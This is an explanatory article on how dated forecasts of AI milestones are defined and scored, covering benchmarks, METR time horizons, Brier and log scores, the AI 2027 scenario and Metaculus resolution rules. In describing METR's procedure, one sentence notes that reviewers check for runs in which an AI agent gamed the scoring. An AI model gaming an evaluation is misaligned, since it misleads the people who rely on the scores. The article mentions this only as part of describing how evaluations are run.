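# Evaluating Fixed-Date Milestone Forecasts for Advanced AI Capabilities

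## What does a fixed-date AI forecast actually claim?

A fixed-date milestone forecast gives a calendar date for a defined achievement in artificial intelligence (AI). The achievement may be a test score, the length of the tasks an AI system can finish, or a broad level of ability such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Researchers have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and several current ones place a decisive milestone in 2027.

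People attach dates to forecasts mostly for practical reasons. Anyone deciding how to save, what to study or which law to draft has to assume something about how much time is left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need his money within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at about 50% (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). A legislature that needs three years to write and phase in a rule can use even a forecast that gives the milestone a 20% chance of arriving within two. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project argued only that people who extrapolate trends and model what drives them will be less unprepared. Dates also make forecasters accountable. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of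 the arrival of superhuman AI, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that concrete predictions make it possible to judge years later who was right.

### Benchmarks, thresholds and resolution criteria

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster specifies what will have happened by then. Often the milestone is reached when an AI system achieves a certain score, called the threshold, on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare AI systems. Six benchmarks recur in the forecasting literature.

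| Benchmark | What a system has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects |
| MATH | Solve problems from high-school mathematics competitions |
| FrontierMath | Solve original, mostly unpublished problems that run up to research level |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair 500 real faults in open-source software, so that the project's tests pass |
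| OSWorld | Carry out everyday tasks on a desktop computer, using its screen, mouse and keyboard |
| Cybench | Break into practice systems in 40 exercises from cybersecurity competitions |

Leading systems neared the ceiling on MMLU and MATH some time ago. Forecasters call such benchmarks saturated because their scores no longer separate one system from another.

Even a numerical threshold needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when a forecast came true. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic set the threshold at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average across the tasks, and required that the AI cost no more per task than a human. Without the cost limit, a system that reached 1.5 at enormous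 expense would count, so the date could come earlier.

Some milestones have no benchmark, so the definition alone has to specify what would count. Lifland and Jurkovic's main forecast concerned the "superhuman coder". A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing AI research coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't include deciding which experiments are worth running. The milestone is reached when the leading company has such a system internally, whether or not the public knows. The forecast also assumes no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious break in supply chains. If a government halted AI development next year, the forecast would no longer apply, so a missed date wouldn't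 count against it.

### Measuring a time horizon

Many recent forecasts use an AI system's time horizon, a measure with no fixed upper limit. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the tasks take a human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks in software engineering and research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

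1. METR assembles self-contained tasks whose success a program can check. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where no reliable time exists, METR falls back on estimates.
3. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring.
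4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, p(t) the predicted chance that the AI succeeds, h the 50% time horizon, and b a number for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/b). If b were 1, a system with a 50% time horizon of four hours would have an 80% time horizon of one hour, and a smaller b would widen the gap. A forecast that mentions "a four-hour horizon" without the success rate has therefore left out something large.

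AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the measure's authors, gives a typical figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This is a measure of how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work on its own, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't mean that the model has even odds of success on each task of that length. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is new to the project, closer to a freelancer than to an employee who knows the code. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across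 Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth at very different absolute levels.

A time horizon at 99% reliability would be closer to what an employer would ask for, but nobody can estimate it yet, according to METR (2026). The estimate would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect system would score only 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero.

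A tenfold gain in time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite because it has too few long tasks. In November it published a new round of evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable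 Tasks* (2026).

### Three forms of forecast

With a milestone defined, a forecaster can still attach a date to it in different ways.

A fixed-date AI forecast gives the probability that AI will cross a threshold by a certain date. In 2018 Kokotajlo entered a 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The entry doesn't give his probabilities for other dates. When the AI Futures Project later reconstructed his views, it guessed that the entry "maybe" meant a 50% chance by 2070, but a forecaster who expected parity either by 2040 or never could have entered the same 30%. The project added that the Metaculus question might resolve before AGI arrived in the stronger sense that Kokotajlo had in mind.

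Forecasters usually predict when a threshold will be crossed by giving a median, the year by which they see a 50% chance, and an interval. An 80% interval should contain the true date with 80% probability. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic gave 2028, with an interval from 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters at FutureSearch jointly gave 2033, with an interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. The medians span five years, but a superhuman coder arriving in any year from 2027 to 2039 would fall within all three intervals.

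A fixed-date forecast can predict the score that AI will have reached on that date. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI system would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th percentile about 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours, though with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her new guess for December was more than 100 hours.

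A forecast of a score can be turned into a probability by a date, provided that both concern the same quantity. Let T be the date on which some system first reaches the threshold s, and S(t) the best score that any system has achieved by date t. A record can only rise, so

P(T ≤ t) = P(S(t) ≥ s)

Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours therefore also meant a 20% chance that some system would reach a 40-hour horizon by the end of 2026. A benchmark forecast can't be converted into an AGI forecast in the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But two forecasters who expect the same rapid gains in scores through 2027 may still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor proxy for it.

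### Median and mode in *AI 2027*

The modal year is the year to which a forecaster gives the highest chance. For AI milestones it tends to fall before the median, because a milestone cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed for decades. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later years. The modal year is 2027, even though the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. The median year is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%.

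*AI 2027* shows how much can go wrong when a reader does not know which of the two a date stands for. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing. By publication, on April 3, 2025, it had moved to 2028, and the other authors' medians ran from the late 2020s into the early 2030s. Scott Alexander, a co-author, said so the same day in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it would have been inconvenient. Lifland has since given much the same account in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, saying that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as the modal year or close to it, and that moving the story by a year or two would have meant a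 great deal of rewriting.

Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one. This is compatible with calling 2027 the most likely year. In the invented distribution above, 2027 has the highest probability of any year and also makes up the fastest fifth of outcomes.

Little of this reached the wider public. The title included a year but no probability, and the AI Futures Project later listed the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* among outlets that had implied the authors were confident of 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". By then Kokotajlo was also saying that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

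A subtler error came in early 2026, when newspapers reported that the forecast had slipped. Four of them compared the old modal year with the output of the project's new model, run with every parameter at its median value. The *Washington Post*, one of the four, also compared that year with Kokotajlo's new median for AGI, December 2030. This made the delay about three and a half years, when it was about two and a half measured from his earlier median, in 2028. The project admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. The admission is fair, because a reader of the scenario alone had little chance of making the right comparison.

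### Who makes these forecasts

Surveys collect dates from many AI researchers, who know the field but mostly have no training in forecasting. Superforecasters have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, but most do not work on AI. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus pool probabilities from anyone who wants to contribute, and prediction markets do something similar with money at stake. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* give dates for a whole sequence of events. The leaders of AI companies can see systems that the public cannot, and they also raise money on the expectations they create. When *AI 2027* appeared, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

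The groups overlap. Lifland helped write *AI 2027* and ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Kokotajlo has been a company employee, a Metaculus user and a scenario author.

Company leaders are the most likely to leave out the probability. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, examines how likely the company thought this was. Some of Anthropic's statements, such as those that begin "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, but others do not. If the date passes without such a system, the prediction will have been a much worse mistake if the company meant 90% than if it meant 30%.

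## How is a dated forecast scored, before and after its date?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. With one, a reader can work out how much worse a missed forecast was if the forecaster meant 90% than if she meant 30%. Most published evaluations use the Brier score, the logarithmic score or both. Let p be the probability that a milestone arrives by its date, and let y be 1 if it arrives and 0 if it does not. Then

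Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = ln p if y = 1, and ln(1 − p) if y = 0

A Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast that was certain and wrong. A log score is 0 at best and has no lower limit. Some statisticians flip its sign and treat it as a penalty, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) does. If the milestone doesn't arrive, a forecaster who gave it 90% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of −2.3, while one who gave it 30% gets 0.09 and −0.36.

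Both rules are strictly proper, so a forecaster can expect her best score only by stating the probability she believes. If she believes q and states p, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the first term is zero only when p equals q. Some evaluations also report accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because a forecast of 51% scores the same as one of 99%. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure.

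### A worked example: the olympiad gold medal

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The table gives their scores and the scores they would have received if AI had not reached that level.

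| Forecast | Brier, gold | Log, gold | Brier, no gold | Log, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | −3.8 | 0.0005 | −0.02 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.5 | 0.007 | −0.09 |
| A coin flip, 50% | 0.25 | −0.7 | 0.25 | −0.7 |

Both groups did far worse on this question than a coin flip would have, but the experts did somewhat better than the superforecasters. The two groups' log scores differ by 1.3, the natural logarithm of 3.7, because the experts' probability of 8.6% was 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%.

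The two rules differ most for forecasts near zero. Someone who had given the gold medal a 0.1% chance would have a Brier score of 0.998, hardly worse than the superforecasters' 0.95, but a log score of −6.9. A forecast of zero would have a log score of minus infinity. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the rules for an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. The expected Brier penalty is the same for a forecast that is too low as for one equally far too high, whereas the log penalty is heavier for the one that is too low. The log score seems the better choice for an important AI milestone that few people expect, but it is more sensitive to wrong resolutions. If judges sometimes resolve questions wrongly, as Paleka and colleagues show, a forecaster can get a better log score by keeping away from 0% and 100% than by stating her true probabilities.

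One event can't show that 2.3% was unreasonable in 2022, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43. It also can't show which group was closer to the truth. Suppose the real chance, given what anyone could have known in 2022, was 5%. The superforecasters were then closer and would have the better Brier score on average, but the experts would have the better log score on average because they erred on the high side. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the evaluator has to choose a rule that suits the purpose.

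People also discuss the gold medal because it was a surprise. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that selecting forecasts by outcome in this way makes even well-calibrated forecasts look too timid. It also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate the chance of a dramatic event if they know that people will check their record only after one happens. Across all 38 resolved questions, which covered climate and weapons as well as AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate.

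With a record of many forecasts, evaluators can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. By the usual statistical standards, it takes well over a hundred independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because 20% of the cardinals she gave a 10% chance became pope, but her forecast is more useful and gets better Brier and log scores.

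An average Brier score can hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events. A forecaster who knows only the base rate expects a score of 0.25 on a question with a 50% base rate, and about 0.05 on a question with a 5% base rate. In a mixed set, a modest improvement on the 50% questions therefore outweighs perfect foresight on the rare events. Anyone interested in early and unlikely AI milestones should look at those questions separately.

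### Scoring a distribution over years

Many AI forecasts give a whole distribution of dates. Let F(x) be the probability that the milestone arrives by time x, and let y now be the date on which it does arrive. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 from then on. For any single x, the squared term is the Brier score of the forecast "by x". The CRPS adds these up over every possible deadline. Lower is better, and the result is in years. The formula works equally well for a forecast of a benchmark score, with the result in percentage points. If the forecaster gives a single number and no spread, the CRPS is simply the distance between the number and the outcome.

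When a forecast uses whole calendar years, a sum replaces the integral, and statisticians call the result the ranked probability score. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2028. One forecaster gave 20% to 2028 and 80% to 2027, while another gave 20% to 2028 and 80% to 2031. Both get a log score of −1.6, because the log score depends only on the probability given to what happened. Their ranked probability scores are 0.64 and 1.92. As *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) notes, probability far from the true outcome is penalized more than probability next to it. This suits dates, because being three years off is a bigger mistake than being one year off.

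Waghmare and Ziegel define the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for distributions with a finite mean, but an AI milestone forecast that leaves some chance of "never" does not have a finite mean. The evaluator therefore has to choose a final year in advance and put all later outcomes, including "never", into one category.

### Comparison with a naive baseline

A forecast that misses by 7 percentage points may be good or poor, depending on how hard the question was. Evaluators therefore compare it with a naive baseline, usually the simple assumption that nothing changes or that the trend continues.

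For a survey that ended in December 2025, the median forecast of the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, was 88%. The best score turned out to be 80.9%, so the forecast was 7 points too high. "No change" would have missed by 9 points or by 26, depending on where one starts. The survey's original reference score was 55%, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached 71.7%, and the organizers updated the figure only several weeks after the survey opened. One can express the gain over a baseline as

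skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / baseline's error)

The forecasters' skill was about 0.23 measured from a starting point of 71.7%, and about 0.73 measured from 55%. The higher figure includes credit for a jump that had already happened. However, Epoch AI found that some respondents did reason from 55%, so neither starting point is right for all of them.

A forecast of "no change" is easy to beat when benchmark scores are rising fast. On Cybench, the hacking benchmark, the median forecast missed by 20 points, the survey's worst benchmark result, but "no change" missed by 47. A trend line is usually a fairer test, but someone has to choose how far back it goes and whether it is straight. Epoch AI read respondents' explanations for another benchmark and found that different people had extrapolated past progress to different answers. The evaluator should write down the baseline before the result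 is known, because afterward it is easy to pick one that any forecast would beat or one that none would.

The baselines can be hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants did not outperform either baseline. The median of their forecasts did better, with weak evidence that it beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributed this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

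### Why twenty hits may be one piece of evidence

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. When o3 came out, the record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 71.7% and the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI observed that FrontierMath and OSWorld scores correlate strongly with scores on coding and research benchmarks, and suggested that a single underlying capability may drive them all. The link is not perfect, since o3 raised the RE-Bench record only from 0.60 to 0.61.

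If n questions all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.9. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 1.2, and adding another hundred benchmarks would barely raise it. A forecaster who correctly predicted that AI would cross twenty thresholds in 2025 may have been right about one thing, the general speed of AI progress that year.

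This also makes rankings of forecasters less reliable. Suppose that AI progress next year will be either fast or slow, with equal probability, and that twenty thresholds will all be met if it is fast and none will be met if it is slow. An honest forecaster says 50% for each threshold and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A gambler who says 95% for each gets almost 0 if progress is fast and about 0.9 if it is slow. Among hundreds of forecasters, some gambler will nearly always rank above the honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues make the same point using a presidential election as the hidden variable, and recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts for each. A good result in 2025 is therefore better evidence of skill if the same person also did well with new forecasts in 2026.

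### Grading before the date

A forecast that AI will do something by the end of 2030 can come true in 2026, but it can't fail until 2030 is over. Before then, the resolved forecasts include only successes. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent milestones a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. At the end of 2026, about ten have arrived. If only those are scored, her 50% forecasts look far too low because every one resolved "yes".

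Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 unscheduled events with a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. Every tally before the last deadline made the forecaster's probabilities look too low. He then examined 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus. Only 35 had a scheduled date still in the future, but including them raised how often events happened, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

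AI questions are very exposed to this. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad…* (2022), a question about the informatics olympiad, could have stayed open until the end of 2079, but it resolved as of February 2025. The mathematics question in the 2022 tournament also asked for the year in which AI would win gold. It could be scored in 2025 only because AI had won, so the superforecasters' poor results are partly due to when the forecasts were scored. The scores in the table above are still correct for the forecast "by 2025", but they are not a random sample of the superforecasters' AI forecasts.

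The remedy is to leave out every question whose scheduled date is still to come, including those that have already resolved "yes", but this throws away data. Lehmann prefers to ask for a probability for each year from the start. The forecaster with 100 milestones could then be judged in 2026 on her 10% forecast, which was right.

### Stretching a scenario

A scenario such as *AI 2027* allows another kind of interim grade because it includes figures for the years before its decisive event. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, estimated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the predicted speed.

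1. Take each quantity for which the scenario gave a figure, such as a benchmark score or a company's valuation.
2. Compare its actual progress since April 2025, when the scenario starts, with its progress in the scenario.
3. Average the results into one multiplier, m.
4. Stretch the rest of the scenario's calendar by that multiplier.

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI did so in October. Something that should have taken two or three months took six, for a pace between a third and a half. The overall figure was about 0.65. The stretching formula is

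new date = April 2025 + (old date − April 2025) / m

*AI 2027* places the takeoff, the phase from fully automated coding to superintelligence, between January and December 2027. Those dates are 21 and 32 months after April 2025. If progress runs at 0.65 times the forecast pace, dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 49 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to May 2029.

These dates depend heavily on the averaging method. Of the 15 individual predictions, 7 concerned computing power. To keep computing power from counting for almost half the result, the AI Futures Project averaged within each category first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

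| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The project's reason for preferring categories is sensible, since the main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce. But the choice moves the projected start of the takeoff by up to eleven months, and nobody had fixed the weights in April 2025.

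The measured pace also depends on the scale. In the scenario, the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario was therefore off by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5. In percentage points, the pace was 2.5 / 13, or 0.19. Many researchers prefer log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score s, because near the ceiling each further point removes a larger share of the remaining failures. In log-odds the pace was 0.16, so the choice of scale makes little difference here. It would make more difference if the forecast were a rise from 90% to 98% and the actual score reached 95%, because the pace would be 0.63 in points and 0.44 in log-odds.

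Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same problem in curves that earlier analysts had fitted to survey answers. They had minimized squared differences between probabilities, which turned one respondent's 90% into 99.98%, a change of only about 10 percentage points but a several-hundredfold change in the odds. Log-odds can also mislead when a benchmark contains faulty tasks. If 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, as Epoch AI reports for SWE-bench Verified, the highest achievable score is below 100%, and progress close to it looks slower than it is.

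Sometimes it isn't clear which prediction to grade. METR's 80% time horizon was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the project's original published graph, which contained an error.

"Uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research, is harder still to score because nobody can observe it directly. After publishing the scenario, its creators concluded that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for the start of the scenario. Comparing the two showed almost no progress, although they thought uplift had grown considerably during the year. The AI Futures Project has said that this "arguably" grades the forecast too harshly. The forecast's starting level was too high, which is a different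 error from predicting the wrong speed of progress.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and got 70% to 90%. This grade is not comparable with the earlier one, because the project had dropped the scenario's older predictions. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of the scenario's clearest misses, so progress had not necessarily sped up as much as the higher grade suggests. Dropping older predictions does make sense for measuring the current pace.

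The largest assumption is that the pace stays constant. The formula slows the takeoff by the same factor as the ordinary growth before it, so eleven months become seventeen. The project did not fully believe this. It expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But in autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That lead is hard to reconcile with a constant pace of 75% of the scenario's predicted speed, because the acceleration drives the scenario's takeoff.

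Even a perfect interim grade would not show whether the forecast is right about the takeoff. Until the takeoff is due, the grade covers only the ordinary growth that comes before it, and people who expect no takeoff may have predicted much the same growth.

### When the modal year passes

The invented forecast from earlier gave the milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027. If 2027 passes without it, the forecast "by the end of 2027" gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of −0.22. These are good scores because the forecaster gave an 80% chance that the milestone would not arrive by then. If a skeptic had given 2027 only 2%, someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust the skeptic slightly more, at 55 to 45. Had the milestone arrived in 2027, that person should have moved to 91 to 9 in the forecaster's favor.

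The miss counts much more against a confident forecaster. A company that meant 90% would have a log score of −2.3, and the odds would move almost tenfold toward the skeptic. Small misses also add up. If a forecaster gives the coming year a 20% chance ten years in a row and the milestone never arrives, her forecasts implied only an 11% chance of that outcome, while the skeptic's 2% a year implied 82%.

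After the miss, the forecaster should divide her remaining probabilities by 0.8. The modal year becomes 2028, with about 19%, and the median moves from 2030 into the 2030s. A slipping date is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith. But the passage of time explains only small shifts. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August and 2030 in November. He had expected little chance of a takeoff in those seven months, so their passing can't explain a two-year shift, and he must have changed his mind about the evidence.

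An evaluator also has to score each forecast as of the day the forecaster made it. A year 2027 without a takeoff would count only slightly against the *AI 2027* team's forecasts of April 2025, when some of their medians fell in the 2030s. It would count more against their forecasts of November 2026. By then Lifland and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

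## Who decides that a milestone has been reached, and by what rule?

Someone has to decide what happened before a forecast can be scored, and revising that decision can change the score even if the technology stays the same. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecaster expected AI to reach 60% on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, by the end of the year. Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

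Some forecasts have no rule for judging them. The investor Nathan Benaich ends the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". He grades his own predictions each year, and of the previous ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, he grades it on all of them. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich never defines AGI, so there will be no conditions to check in a year.

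### The four tests of "weakly general AI"

Since January 2020, Metaculus users have forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. The rules in *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) list four tests that a typical college-educated person should find easy.

- **Turing test.** A judge chats by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The system must reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
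- **Winograd schemas.** These are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the system has to work out what "it" is. It must score at least 90%.
- **SAT mathematics.** The system must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
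- **Montezuma's Revenge.** The system must learn this old Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

One unified system has to do all four tasks. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game, so a developer can't just combine four specialist programs. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers credibly state that it could pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. The official date is then the day someone first described the system in public, which may be long before the vote.

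The median forecast has changed a lot. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the first three figures below. The others come from the Metaculus page for the same question, now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

| When people forecast | Median date | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | 30 years |
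| About mid-2022 | October 2042 | 20 years |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 years |
| Early 2025 | 2026 | About a year |
| Mid-2025 | February 2027 | About 1.5 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months |

Between July 2023 and October 2025, the median moved 21 months later, although AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the same period. On October 26, 2026, the Metaculus median was September 3, 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029. Forecasters as a group therefore gave a 25% chance to dates more than a month in the past. Some of this may come from entries that nobody has updated, but it can also be a sensible forecast, because judges might decide in 2027 that a system from 2026 had qualified.

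Metaculus has a harder question about "general AI", which adds a two-hour adversarial Turing test, expert knowledge in many fields and the assembly of a model car. Its median forecast moved from June 2033 to November 2030 between October 2025 and October 2026. Over the same year, the median for weakly general AI moved by only six weeks. Forecasters seem to have become much more optimistic about AI without expecting the easier question to close much sooner, probably in part because of that question's detailed resolution rules.

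### How an old test can hold a question open

A system has to pass all four tests, so the slowest one sets the date. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which a unified system could first pass each test, then

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

and the chance that the question resolves by a given date can't exceed the chance for the least likely test. Someone also has to bother to run the tests, or at least to claim a pass. If there is a 95% chance that a capable system exists by the end of 2027, but only a 30% chance that anyone demonstrates it, the right forecast is about 29%.

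The Winograd schema test was the first that programs passed. Its designers wanted a test that a program couldn't pass by picking up statistical patterns from large amounts of text. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that statistical methods did far better than anyone had anticipated. A pass therefore shows less than Metaculus users might have supposed in 2020.

A system that can win gold at the olympiad should do well on SAT mathematics, but the Metaculus rules originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Developers rarely publish everything they train on, so an outsider could hardly have checked this. Metaculus later dropped the clause, which made the milestone easier to reach and slightly changed the event that earlier forecasters had predicted.

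The Turing test is harder to settle because the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, ended after 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the 2018 final. Each of four judges questioned every chatbot for 25 minutes alongside a human, and a chatbot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The essay calls this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it.

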